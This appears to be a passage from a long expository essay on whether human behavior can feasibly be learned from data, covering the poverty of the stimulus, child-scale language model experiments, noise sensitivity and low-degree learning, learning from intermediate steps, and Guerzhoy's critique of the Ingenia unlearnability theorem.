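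Finally, all humans might be born with the same key and use it to fill the gaps in what they observe. Every learner would then fill the gaps in the same way, so the custom would survive, but a machine without the key could not predict the unseen verdicts. A rule's survival in a chain of human learners shows that it is easy for human brains to learn, but an artificial learner may lack the inductive bias that makes it easy.

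### Are the options innately few?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that children have such an advantage, in what is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. What a child hears is compatible with many grammars, and Chomsky held that children reliably choose the right one because universal grammar rules out the others.

Yes-or-no questions are a standard example. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, an English speaker moves "will", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front, although "did" comes earlier. Sentences that clearly favor this rule over moving the first auxiliary made up only 0.22 percent of those Yang and colleagues examined, and an earlier estimate was below 0.1 percent. Yet in one study, children between about four and a half and six got such questions right 80 percent of the time.

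Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, show that language can in principle be learned without universal grammar. Their ideal learner looks for the shortest program that could have produced everything it has heard, and uses that program to predict what comes next. They assume only that speech comes from a computable process with random influences. Under this assumption, the learner's expected squared prediction errors add up to a finite total however long it listens, by a theorem Solomonoff proved in 1978. Chater and Vitányi prove that the learner can also learn to judge which sentences are grammatical and to produce speech much like what it has heard.

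The learner does not need correction, because it treats the absence of a construction as evidence. If an overly permissive grammar gives 10 percent of its probability to sentences that nobody says, each sentence the learner hears takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, more bits to encode than under the correct grammar. If stating the missing restriction takes 100 bits, the correct grammar gives the shorter description after about 660 sentences.

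Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that no computer can run their learner and that their theorems allow it unlimited data. The learner would also eventually learn a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key. Like the Occam bound, the result shows that the data contain enough information, but not that a child or a computer could extract it. Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, criticize the debate for focusing on the lack of corrections. They think the real difficulty is the amount of computation needed to construct a hypothesis from the data.

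Their criticism also applies to the nativist reply that children succeed only because innate constraints leave them few options. Suppose universal grammar left 100 yes-or-no settings open. A child would probably hear enough sentences to choose among the 2¹⁰⁰ possible grammars, but a brain performs only about 2⁸⁴ operations in five years, too few to try them all. The innate principles would also have to make the search easy, perhaps by letting the child work out each setting separately from particular sentences.

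Even if the nativists are right, the argument from children shows that an efficient learner exists, because the innate principles are part of that learner. But anyone building one must find those principles, copy their effect, or make up for their absence with more data.

### Models trained on child-sized data

Language models provide a partial test because their designers do not normally build in any grammar. Yang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on 10 to 100 million words of mostly transcribed speech and simple stories. They then showed each model pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical point and checked whether it gave the grammatical one the higher probability, which would happen half the time by chance.

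For some models, the researchers removed all the sentences they had identified as direct examples of the rules. Trained on 10 million words, these models still scored above chance on all four kinds of rule, including 56 percent on questions and 68 percent on certain restrictions on where words like "who" can come from. Removing the direct examples had no consistent effect. The models must have learned something about the rules from other sentences, which weakens the claim that learning them without direct examples requires innate grammar.

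More data improved accuracy on some rules more than others. With 100 million words, accuracy was still only 52 percent on questions but reached 73 percent on reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself". Children in an earlier study improved from 58 percent at around age four to 89 percent at around six. The tests for children and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but children seem to need less data to learn most of the rules.

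*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews similar experiments, many of them from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on at most 10 or 100 million words. On a broad grammar test of 67,000 sentence pairs, the best model reviewed scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent. But the models go over their data several times, so one that reads 100 million words ten times processes a billion.

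Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor prove that language learning requires innate grammar. They also find that training on speech to children instead of encyclopedia text has no consistent effect on grammar scores. This could mean that the models miss something children use, such as who is speaking to them.

Meaning and world knowledge may be harder for these models to learn than grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports on models trained on transcripts of videos from individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, their grammar improved acceptably, but their knowledge of meanings and of the world improved less than that of models trained on synthetic text. Without the video, the models could not see what the words referred to. Yang and colleagues note that blind children also learn language, so sight can't be essential,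 but blind children still touch things and interact with people.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* finds that children learn words faster as they move through early childhood, while language models do not speed up, even when trained on speech to children. Some of children's advantage in learning may therefore develop after birth. The experiments suggest that children have a better inductive bias than the models, but do not show whether this comes from innate knowledge of grammar or a better general way of learning.

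### Finding, copying or replacing the bias

The most direct approach is to guess what the bias is and build it in. Yang and colleagues tried three candidates in models trained on 10 million words. They first trained one group of models on strings of nested brackets. They made a second group's attention follow each sentence's grammatical structure. A third group focused on nearby words at first and gradually used more context, to imitate a child's growing memory. The second and third biases improved scores on general grammar tests, but none of the three consistently helped with the rules that nativists emphasize.

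McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, copied a bias from one learner to another. They started with a Bayesian model that assigns each language an explicit probability before seeing any data. They trained a neural network on many artificial languages drawn from this model until the network had a similar bias, and then trained it on English. They report that this makes it possible to learn from limited natural data. The method shows that a bias can be transferred once someone has written it down, but researchers designed this one, and nobody has extracted such a bias from a child.

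A much less specific bias already helps to some extent. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network on 150 billion symbols from random artificial sources, with a new source for every sequence. To predict a sequence, the network had to work out its source from scratch, much as the extrapolator in Pessiland does with random programs. The training data contained no human language.

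The network then processed Wikipedia text in six languages, without any further training. It started at 8 bits per byte, the same as random guessing, and after 1 million bytes reached between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. A million bytes of English is about 200,000 words, which a child hears in six days to two months. Learning spelling and common phrases also improves the score, so the result doesn't show that the network understood the text or knew its grammar. Its predictions also remained worse than those of models trained on trillions of words.

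The network's failures depended on its bias too. It learned to predict several sequences that follow mathematical rules, but it never predicted the binary digits of π better than chance. A short program computes those digits, and a person who recognized π could predict all of them.

Replacing the bias with data has been the most successful approach so far. GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent on every part of Yang and colleagues' test, so an artificial learner does not need the child's bias to learn English grammar. However, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much text as children. That much text is available because millions of people follow the same conventions, but data about Alice can come only from her.

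Extra data would not help if the missing bias were a shared secret key, as in the toy chain. The success of large models is therefore evidence that the shared rules of English do not depend on such a key.

### Asking questions and keeping secrets

Besides listening, children can point at an animal and ask what it is called, or say something and see whether they get what they want. This kind of interaction can affect what is efficiently learnable. Kearns and Valiant's hardness result for finite automata applies to learners that only see random examples. Dana Angluin proved in 1987 that a learner can efficiently learn these automata if it can ask about inputs of its choice and receives a counterexample whenever its hypothesis is wrong. A child's success therefore does not guarantee that a machine could learn the same behavior from recordings.

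Children may not depend heavily on such help for grammar. Chater and Vitányi note that parents rarely correct ungrammatical sentences and that children seem unwilling to use the corrections they get. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of Tsimane children, who hear very little speech directed at them. A machine could also ask questions, if people were willing to answer.

More importantly, the argument covers only what one generation passes to the next. A child raised by Alice will learn her language and probably many of her manners, but not how to predict exactly what she says next, because speaking English doesn't require that. If she uses a secret key to generate passwords, the key can be lost when she dies without affecting anyone else's behavior.

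Some individual differences, such as a family's favorite names and phrases, are easy to learn. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) finds that models trained on one child's surroundings become strongly specialized to those surroundings. Much of this specialization involves a small fraction of the words, and a simple model that counts words reproduces it.

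A learner that already knows the shared language and customs only has to learn how Alice differs from other people, so it needs fewer observations of her. This prior knowledge doesn't help it find a secret key.

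## Assumptions about behavior that would make it learnable

The behavior that Alice does not pass on to others could still be learnable if it had a suitable structure. Theorists have proved learnability for rules whose answers rarely change when the question changes slightly, and for data that include the steps leading to each answer.

### How much small changes matter

Write each bit of a question as +1 or −1, and Alice's answer as +1 for yes and −1 for no. Noise at rate ε flips each bit of the question independently with probability ε. The noise sensitivity of a rule f is the probability that this changes the answer:

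NS_ε(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(N_ε(x))],

where x is a uniformly random question and N_ε(x) is its noisy version. Rubinfeld and Yudin (2026), in *Lecture 18*, work through several examples. For 100-bit questions, the approximate values are:

| Rule | Answers that change at 1% noise | Answers that change at 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one bit | 1% | 10% |
| Majority of three bits | 1.5% | 14% |
| Majority of 99 bits | 5% | 20% |
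| Pseudorandom function | 32% | 50% |
| Parity of all 100 bits | 43% | 50% |

A pseudorandom function has to be this sensitive, because otherwise a simple test could tell it apart from a random function. A random function gives unrelated answers to any two questions, however similar they are. If a tester asked it 200 yes-or-no questions, then asked each again with one bit flipped, about 100 answers would change, while far fewer would change for a stable rule. Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, prove that shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates are stable in this sense, which explains why they cannot compute pseudorandom functions.

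### Why a stable rule is easy to learn

Any rule on n bits is a weighted sum of parities. For a set S of positions, let χ_S(x) be the product of the bits at those positions. Its weight is its correlation with the rule, f̂(S) = E[f(x) · χ_S(x)], and

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · χ_S(x).

The majority of three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The squared weights add up to 1, so f̂(S)² is the share of the rule that belongs to the set S. In the example, each of the four terms has a share of ¼.

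Noise does the most damage to large sets. At 10 percent noise, a single bit keeps a correlation of 0.8 with its old value, but a product of ten bits keeps only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Taking all the sets together gives an exact formula:

NS_ε(f) = ½ − ½ Σ_S (1 − 2ε)^|S| · f̂(S)².

For the majority of three bits at 10 percent noise, this is ½ − ½(¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.512), or 13.6 percent.

A stable rule therefore cannot have much of its share in large sets. *Learning Intersections and Thresholds of Halfspaces* (Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2002) states that the sets with more than 1/ε positions have a total share below 2.32 · NS_ε(f). If that total is small, the rule is close to a polynomial of low degree, a sum of terms that each multiply only a few bits.

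Linial and colleagues' low-degree algorithm learns such a rule by estimating those terms.

1. Choose a degree d and collect Alice's answers to m uniformly random questions.
2. For every set S of at most d positions, multiply each answer by χ_S(x) and take the average. This estimates f̂(S).
3. To predict the answer to a new question, add up the estimates times the parities, and say yes if the total is positive.

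If the prediction is wrong, the total differs from the true answer by at least 1. So the error rate is at most the average squared difference, which is the share of the sets left out plus the error in the estimates. Since there are roughly n^d sets, the algorithm needs on the order of (n^d/ε) · log(n^d/δ) answers. For a fixed degree d, the number of answers and the running time are both polynomial in n.

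Suppose Alice answers each 100-bit question with the majority of bits 17, 42 and 80, and the observer sets d = 1. After 1,000 answers, which take her about half an hour, each average is typically off by 0.03. The averages for bits 17, 42 and 80 are near 0.5 and the rest are near 0. If the observer ignores the small ones, the total is about ½(x₁₇ + x₄₂ + x₈₀), whose sign always matches Alice's answer. The general theorem guarantees only that the error is not much above 25 percent, because its bound counts the omitted product of the three bits entirely as error.

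The observer usually does not know the rule's form, only that it is stable. Suppose Alice says yes half the time, and 10 percent noise changes 12 percent of her answers. That much noise changes at least 10 percent of the answers under any rule that gives yes half the time, so sets of two or more positions account for only 2 percentage points. By the exact formula, if a rule were made up only of sets of four or more positions, the noise would change at least 29.5 percent of the answers, which is 19.5 points above the minimum. Such sets can therefore make up at most 2/19.5, or about 10 percent, of the total.

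With d = 3 there are 166,751 sets to estimate, and 3.3 million answers are enough to keep the expected estimation error to 5 percent. Alice would need 77 days of nonstop answering to give that many, and the observer could then expect to predict at least 85 percent of her answers. If the observer had to include sets of up to nine positions, there would be about 2 trillion sets to estimate, and Alice could not give enough answers in a lifetime.

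The approach still works even though people's answers are not perfectly consistent. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) describes how Kalai and others adapted it in 2008 by fitting a low-degree polynomial that minimizes the average absolute error. This gives an agnostic learner for the same kinds of rules, meaning one that does not require any rule to fit the data perfectly.

### Decisions that combine a few judgments

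Klivans and colleagues apply this to rules that combine several weighted sums. Suppose Alice decides whether to accept an invitation based on whether it is convenient, whether she likes the people and whether she can afford it. Each of these judgments depends on whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold. Noise at rate ε changes each judgment with probability at most 8.54√ε, whatever the weights. It can change her decision only if it changes at least one judgment, so with k judgments it changes her decision with probability at most 8.54k√ε.

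This holds however she combines the judgments. If the questions are uniformly random and ε is below 1/k², a learner can therefore learn any function of k weighted sums to accuracy ε in time n^O(k²/ε²). That time is polynomial in n for a fixed number of judgments and a fixed accuracy.

The guarantee is weak in practice. Even for one weighted sum and ε = 0.05, Klivans and colleagues' bound requires sets of up to (20/0.05)² = 160,000 positions, so it gives no saving for a 100-bit question. Linear programming easily handles a single weighted sum, but it does not extend to arbitrary combinations of several. The number of judgments is also in the exponent, so the theorem would not help if Alice's answer depended on thousands of neurons in a way that no small set of judgments summarizes.

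### What the theorem assumes about the questions

All these guarantees assume that the questions are uniformly random strings. Natural questions are far from uniformly random, but the assumption cannot simply be dropped, because a rule can be perfectly stable on the questions people ask and still be impossible to learn.

Suppose every question is a 128-bit message in which each bit appears 11 times. Alice recovers the message by taking a majority vote over each group of 11, then applies a pseudorandom function to it. If noise flips 1 percent of the bits, the votes correct the errors so reliably that her answer changes less than once in ten million times. Yet an efficient learner cannot predict her answers to new messages. The theorem does not apply because the same noise would change her answer nearly half the time on uniformly random strings, where many of the votes are close.

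Alice understands a sentence despite a few typing errors, but that only shows that her reading is robust. Her response could still be a complicated function of the sentence's meaning.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the distribution of inputs determines which features count as low-degree. Researchers have relaxed the assumption in several ways:

- Wimmer, in *Agnostically learning under permutation invariant distributions*, extends the method to distributions in which shuffling the bits of a question leaves its probability unchanged. English does not qualify, since shuffling the letters of a likely sentence almost always produces nonsense.
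- Klivans and colleagues cover every distribution if the weights are whole numbers that add up to at most w. The running time is then n^O(k² log w)/ε. This may suit people who weigh a few considerations roughly.
- For arbitrary weights and distributions, Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, give an algorithm that runs in time 2^(√n · (log n)^O(k)). It is the first to beat time of order 2ⁿ substantially even when Alice says yes only if two weighted sums both reach their thresholds.

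Two judgments can be learned to a fixed accuracy in polynomial time if the questions are random, but the best known algorithm that works without this assumption takes more than polynomial time.

Whether people's responses are stable in the relevant sense is an open empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the task. Rewording an invitation politely will seldom change Alice's reply, but inserting "not" may reverse it. In the password scheme of Blocki and colleagues, replacing one of the two images that determine j usually sends the user to a different image, so the user's response usually changes too. An unstable rule can still be easy to learn. Parity, for example, is unstable, but a learner can find a parity rule by solving linear equations. Stability on suitable questions is therefore sufficient for learnability but not necessary.

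### Structure from physics

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) uses the laws of physics to explain why neural networks with millions of parameters can classify images, although there are vastly more possible functions on images than networks of that size. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue that physical processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible data sets, and that this fraction suits neural networks.

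Physicists call the negative logarithm of the probability of the data the Hamiltonian. It is often a polynomial of degree 2 to 4, and two further properties make it simpler. Locality means that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and symmetry means that the same law holds everywhere.

One of their examples is a microphone that records the air pressure at n moments. If the Hamiltonian has degree 2, it has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 parameters, or 501,501 for 1,000 moments. If each moment interacts only with the next, about 2,000 parameters are left. If the interaction is also the same at all times, only three are left.

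By the Occam bound, a network with fewer parameters needs less data. But Lin and colleagues state that their work covers what networks can express and how large they must be, not how quickly a network can find good parameters. They also warn that if someone observes only some of the variables in a simple system, the distribution of those variables is generally complicated. This applies to anyone observing Alice, because although the physics of her brain is local, the record contains only her situations and responses and omits billions of interacting variables.

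A computer running AES obeys the same local, symmetric laws, and nobody knows how to predict its output. Lin and colleagues mention cryptography as a deliberate attempt to defeat pattern-finding. They expect drawings, text and music to resemble the natural data that inspired them much more than they resemble random functions. This is plausible for most of what people produce, but they don't measure it. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis in the same tradition, also treats locality and composition from smaller parts as the two key principles behind deep learning.

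### Functions built from small parts

Composition looks like a promising restriction, because people seem to build complex thoughts from simple ones. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio and collaborators call a function compositionally sparse if it consists of polynomially many parts, each of which depends on only a few variables. They showed that to approximate such a function of d variables to accuracy ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, while a deep network with the right connections needs about dε^(−2). For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁰⁰ parameters compared with 10,000, up to constant factors.

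Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, including Poggio, prove in *Position* (2025) that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. They turn the function's program into a circuit of polynomial size and split any gate with many inputs into gates with two. For example, an AND of 12 inputs becomes a tree of 11 two-input ANDs.

This makes the property nearly useless for deciding whether Alice is learnable. If every fast program has it, then pseudorandom functions have it too. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Goldreich and colleagues' hardness result. Composition explains why a small deep network can represent Alice's rule, but not how a learner could find that network.

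*How DNNs break the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) analyzes how much data it takes to learn functions computed in stages. In one example, each stage has half as many variables as the last. With five stages, halving the error bound takes about 4 times as much data if the learner exploits the stages, but about 4 billion times as much if it treats the function as a single piece. However, the result assumes that training has already found a network that fits the data, and cryptography can make finding one infeasible.

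Some compositional functions are easy to learn because their parts show up separately in the output. Danhofer and colleagues cite the example of staircase functions, studied by Abbe and others. Suppose Alice gives each 100-bit question the score x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, up to a product of ten bits. The observer does not know which ten positions she uses or in what order. The observer can find the first position by checking which of the 100 bits correlates with the score, then find the second by multiplying that bit by each of the other 99 and checking which product correlates. Finding all ten positions this way takes 955 checks.

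If the score were only the final product, no smaller product would correlate with it, and an observer looking for correlations would have to search about 17 trillion sets of ten positions. Human behavior might often resemble a staircase, with finer distinctions modifying crude tendencies, but none of these results establishes that it does.

### When the data include the steps

People sometimes reveal the parts of a computation directly, for instance by showing their working or thinking aloud, whereas a staircase reveals them only indirectly. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies how such data helps next-token predictors, which read a sequence of symbols and predict the next one. It proves that for every efficiently computable function, there is a set of worked examples from which even a very simple predictor can efficiently learn the function.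 This predictor chooses each symbol using weighted sums of the earlier ones.

The proof uses the threshold circuits that served earlier as a model of neurons.

1. Write the function as a circuit of T threshold gates and put the gates in an order in which each comes after the gates that feed into it.
2. For each example, write down the question and then the output of every gate in order. The last output is the answer.
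3. Each gate is a weighted sum of symbols that are already on the page. The learner can therefore learn the gates one at a time, for example by linear programming.
4. If each learned gate is wrong on at most a fraction ε/T of the examples, the whole chain is right on at least 1 − ε of them.

When the predictor later answers a new question, it writes out the steps itself and uses each one to compute the next.

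Parity illustrates the method. Suppose Alice says yes if an odd number of seven particular bits are 1 (writing bits as 0 and 1 again), and the observer does not know which seven. No single weighted sum computes this rule. Let s be the number of those bits that are 1, and suppose she writes down three symbols:

- a, which is 1 if s is at least 4;
- b, which is 1 if s − 4a is at least 2;
- c, which is 1 if s − 4a − 2b is at least 1.

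If s is 5, she writes 1, 0, 1, which is 5 in binary. The last symbol is 1 exactly when s is odd. Each symbol follows a weighted-sum rule once the earlier ones are available, so the observer can learn all three. For a parity of up to 100 bits, seven symbols are enough. Malach proves that, in general, the number of symbols grows only with the logarithm of n.

Learners that rely on statistical averages, including common forms of gradient descent, can need exponentially many steps to find a parity from the answers alone, so the extra symbols make a large difference for them.

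Seeing the intermediate steps can make even a pseudorandom function easy to learn. AES begins by comparing the question with the key bit by bit. If Alice wrote down the result of this step, an observer could work out the whole key from a single question. In the password scheme, a user who says "nine plus three is twelve, so I look at image two, which is seven" reveals three secret digits. Each answer uses about five images, so someone who heard every step would know the digits for all 100 images after about 100 answers.

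This does not contradict the hardness results, which are about data containing only questions and answers. Malach writes that the difficulty of learning has not disappeared, because someone has to supply the steps. He calls the number of steps a function requires its length complexity, and shows that shorter records can make learning harder. For example, if each step can take the parity of up to two earlier symbols, the parity of 100 question bits takes 99 steps, and a learner has only 4,950 pairs of question bits to consider. If each step can combine up to ten symbols, it takes 11 steps, but there are 17 trillion groups of ten to consider.

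Malach trained a fairly simple network to multiply four-digit numbers from examples that showed each step of the calculation. The network got 96.9 percent of new problems exactly right. A program can generate unlimited examples of this kind, and training used 100 million of them. Malach compared the network with other models but not with the same network trained on answers alone, so the experiment does not show how much the steps helped.

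Danhofer and colleagues reach a similar theorem from compositional sparsity. A learner can acquire any efficiently computable function if it has training data for each of the function's small parts. They suggest that human text supplies some of this data, because it contains explanations and intermediate results as well as conclusions, and that this may explain some of the reasoning abilities of language models. They leave open how many intermediate steps a learner needs, and of what kind, which matters a good deal for data produced by people because they rarely write down every step.

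### Learning from questions unlike the test

A learner can also find a hidden rule from data that show no steps, if the data include unusually informative questions. Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* that if one-way functions exist, some rules can be learned only from examples that differ from those used to test the learner.

The construction takes a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key and changes its answers to 128 special questions, the numbers 0 to 127 in binary, so that each answer gives a different bit of the key. A uniformly random question is special with probability 2⁻¹²¹, so an observer who asks random questions will practically never see one and learns nothing useful. An observer who instead draws at random from the special questions needs about 700 answers on average to see all of them. Alice could give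 those in under 25 minutes, and the observer could then use the key to predict her answers to every other question.

Pérez-Guijarro notes that the example depends on some questions being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether more natural examples exist. There may be rough human counterparts. Someone who wants to predict how Alice will handle customers might learn more from watching her train an apprentice for an hour than from a year of sales records. Her diary might be similarly informative to a biographer. But the training session and the diary probably contain reasons and intermediate steps as well as unusual situations.

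### How much thinking leaves a record

Guerzhoy uses intermediate steps to answer the objection that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict. Working memory is small, so people need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may be easier if the data include these written steps, and removing them may leave a problem as unnatural as the one-time pad example. In general, anyone free to choose which data to leave out can make learning impossible.

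This is a good reply where the written work exists. Long multiplication, proofs, essay drafts and the revision histories of computer programs all show some of the steps people took to reach a result. Many of these steps follow procedures that people share, so the observer can learn them from anyone's papers and needs Alice's own only for what is particular to her.

But written steps are often incomplete or misleading. A mathematician's published proof usually omits the failed attempts that led to it. A judge's opinion gives reasons for a decision, but they may not be the ones that produced it. Malach's theorem requires each step to follow from the earlier ones by a simple rule, and an explanation written afterward may not meet that requirement, even if it is plausible.

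Most thinking leaves no such record. At the rates given earlier, a person's brain may perform 10¹⁶ operations for every bit of behavior. Alice cannot say which features made a face familiar or how a particular word came to mind. If her brain contained the AES circuit described earlier, and she were aware of what each of its 50,000 gates had done for a single answer, she would still need 83 minutes to report it at 10 bits per second.

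Her behavior would be much easier to learn for an observer who could record her neurons. If neurons behaved like threshold gates and the record included all of them, the observer could learn each neuron's weighted-sum rule separately from its inputs and output. By Malach's argument, even a pseudorandom function in her brain would then be learnable. Real neurons are noisier and more complicated than threshold gates, and situation–behavior pairs contain no record of neural activity.

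Guerzhoy's reply therefore works best for slow, deliberate calculation on paper. It does not cover quick judgments, because their steps were never in the data to be removed. Alice did not write them down, and in many cases she could not have.

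## A claimed proof of unlearnability and the evidence of trained models

Guerzhoy made the point about written steps while criticizing a claimed proof that learning from human data cannot feasibly produce human-like AI. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, but deny that anyone can rebuild it in practice.

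### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw situation–behavior pairs at will from a distribution 𝒟 of human behavior. The pairs contain no errors or irrelevant details, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The pairs may come from a group of people or a single person, so 𝒟 could be Alice's behavior distribution.

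Each situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s contains those that a human might display in situation s. Ingenia has room for a program of at most K bits. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A within that limit such that, with probability at least δ(n) over the sampling,

Pr_{s∼𝒟}[ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance level, the success rate of a machine that picks behaviors uniformly at random. δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be non-negligible, meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. Ingenia may therefore fail most of the time, and a successful program only has to do slightly better than chance.

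This is a very weak requirement. Suppose the behavior is a typed reply of 20 characters, each a letter or a space. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ such strings. If a trillion of them would be natural replies to some remark, a random string is natural with probability 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. A machine that replied naturally one time in a hundred would do about 400 trillion times better than chance. The machine would not have to predict Alice's own reply, since any reply a human might give counts.

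An impossibility proof is stronger if it rules out even such modest success. Van Rooij and colleagues also allow every candidate program to run in polynomial time, so they say their result would hold even if all human thinking were computationally easy.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof relies on a problem that Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. Van Rooij and colleagues call it Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can sample pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one. It also receives a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

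- Some efficient program of length at most k gives the right y for every x.
- No program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above ½ + 2^(−n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With c = ½ and n = 400, the second case allows an advantage of about one in a million over coin tossing. The two cases differ greatly, but the solver gets only the samples, not the program to test.

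An efficient learner for AI-by-Learning would make the problem easy:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behavior, and set K = k.
2. Run the learner many times and keep the program from each run.
3. Test every program on fresh pairs.
4. If the best program is noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Suppose the learner succeeds in only 1 percent of its runs, and the programs from successful runs are right 51 percent of the time. The probability that 460 runs all fail is about 1 percent. Testing each program on 250,000 fresh pairs reliably distinguishes 51 percent accuracy from 50 percent. The learner therefore almost certainly finds a program that beats chance in the first case, but it cannot in the second, because no program of the permitted length beats chance there.

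So an efficient learner would give a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and therefore for every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable and call this the Ingenia Theorem. The theorem assumes that no such algorithm exists, which is widely believed but unproved.

That assumption is weaker than the existence of one-way functions, which the tree of Goldreich and colleagues requires. The result is also weaker, because the reduction works only if the learner's program has length at most k. A learner with more memory might find a longer program that also does well in the second case, and step 4 would then give the wrong answer.

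The limit on program length matters in Heuristica, the possible world where NP problems are easy on average but hard in the worst case. The Ingenia Theorem would be true there, yet Hirahara and Nanashima later showed that an efficient learner could predict every efficient source in the same world. The two results are compatible because this learner may use a program longer than K.

### Human behavior or any distribution

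Guerzhoy's main objection is that the proof does not concern human behavior. Guerzhoy points out that 𝒟 is the distribution of human situation–behavior pairs in the informal description of Ingenia's task, but in the full proof it is any distribution that a polynomial-time algorithm can sample. A version of the critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper.

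The reduction takes a learner that supposedly solves AI-by-Learning and runs it on an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. A learner might work on human data and still produce nothing useful on that instance. To get a contradiction, van Rooij and colleagues must assume that the learner works for every samplable distribution. They therefore refute only the existence of a universal learner. As Guerzhoy notes, researchers have known since Valiant's 1984 paper that, under standard assumptions, some easily computed functions are not learnable.

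To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behavior with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The same proof then seems to show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do this well in 2012. Guerzhoy admits that the networks might have succeeded at an intractable task, so he adds a simpler example, learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is a weighted-sum rule, which linear programming can learn for images of any size, yet with the same substitution the proof would imply that learning it is intractable.

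Apart from some conditions on the programming language, the proof requires only that 𝒟 be samplable. No step uses the generality of human thinking, so a defender cannot set aside photograph classification on the grounds that it is a narrow task with a fixed set of answers. Van Rooij and colleagues do distinguish narrow tasks from general human thinking, contrasting a chess program with a person who can play chess, wonder why an opponent left angrily and later put the episode in a novel.

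Van Rooij and colleagues also describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Ingenia has perfect data and a very low standard to meet. Guerzhoy replies that these assumptions make the task easier, but that requiring the learner to cope with arbitrary distributions may make it harder. To establish a lower bound, van Rooij and colleagues would need to prove that learning from arbitrary distributions is never harder than learning from people.

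According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that the proof's restriction to distributions that can be sampled in polynomial time is significant. The restriction does make the result more relevant to the physical world. Blanc and colleagues note that if drawing even one example takes more than polynomial time, learning is slow whatever the learner does. But the restriction excludes very little. Human chess moves obey the rules, photographs have a layered structure, and people seldom write strings with invalid syntax, yet a sampler that produces illegal moves or garbled text can be just as efficient as one that imitates people.

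Guerzhoy considers whether the distribution of human behavior might be "almost" arbitrary in some sense that would repair the proof. He thinks such a result would be highly interesting, but nobody has proved one. Proving it would require a precise definition of humanlike behavior and an argument that covers learners with an inductive bias suited to human behavior.

The common objection that brains are efficient does not answer the theorem, because van Rooij and colleagues already grant that 𝒟 is samplable and that the programs behind it are fast. But the theorem also gives no reason to think that human behavior is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy says that he has not proved such behavior learnable either.

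Applying the theorem to people would require finding hard instances in actual human behavior. The password function of Blocki and colleagues is a modest candidate, but it requires a user who has deliberately memorized a random secret.

### Are current systems decoys?

Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that existing AI systems must fail to approximate human behavior. They reason that engineers build these systems with feasible procedures, and that no feasible procedure solves AI-by-Learning. They call the systems decoys because, on their view, the systems seem human in casual use but are wrong in exponentially many situations, as rigorous tests reveal.

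Van Rooij and Guest held to this position in a 2026 article that presents the theorem as a result about human-level cognition. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning, and that careful tests or even commonsense questions are enough to unmask today's systems.

Applying the theorem to existing systems has the same gap as the proof, because human behavior might be an easy instance of a problem that is intractable in general. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers cannot get around the theorem by building systems that learn language, perception and reasoning separately, because efficiently learning and combining the parts would be an efficient way to learn the whole. The argument is valid, but it too assumes that learning human behavior in particular is intractable.

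The theorem also gives no size at which learning must fail. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may succeed for small n, and expect the resources it requires to become astronomical at the complexity of real human situations. Because the theorem is about growth, no result at a fixed size can refute it, and it cannot show that a particular system, tested on situations of a particular length, is a decoy.

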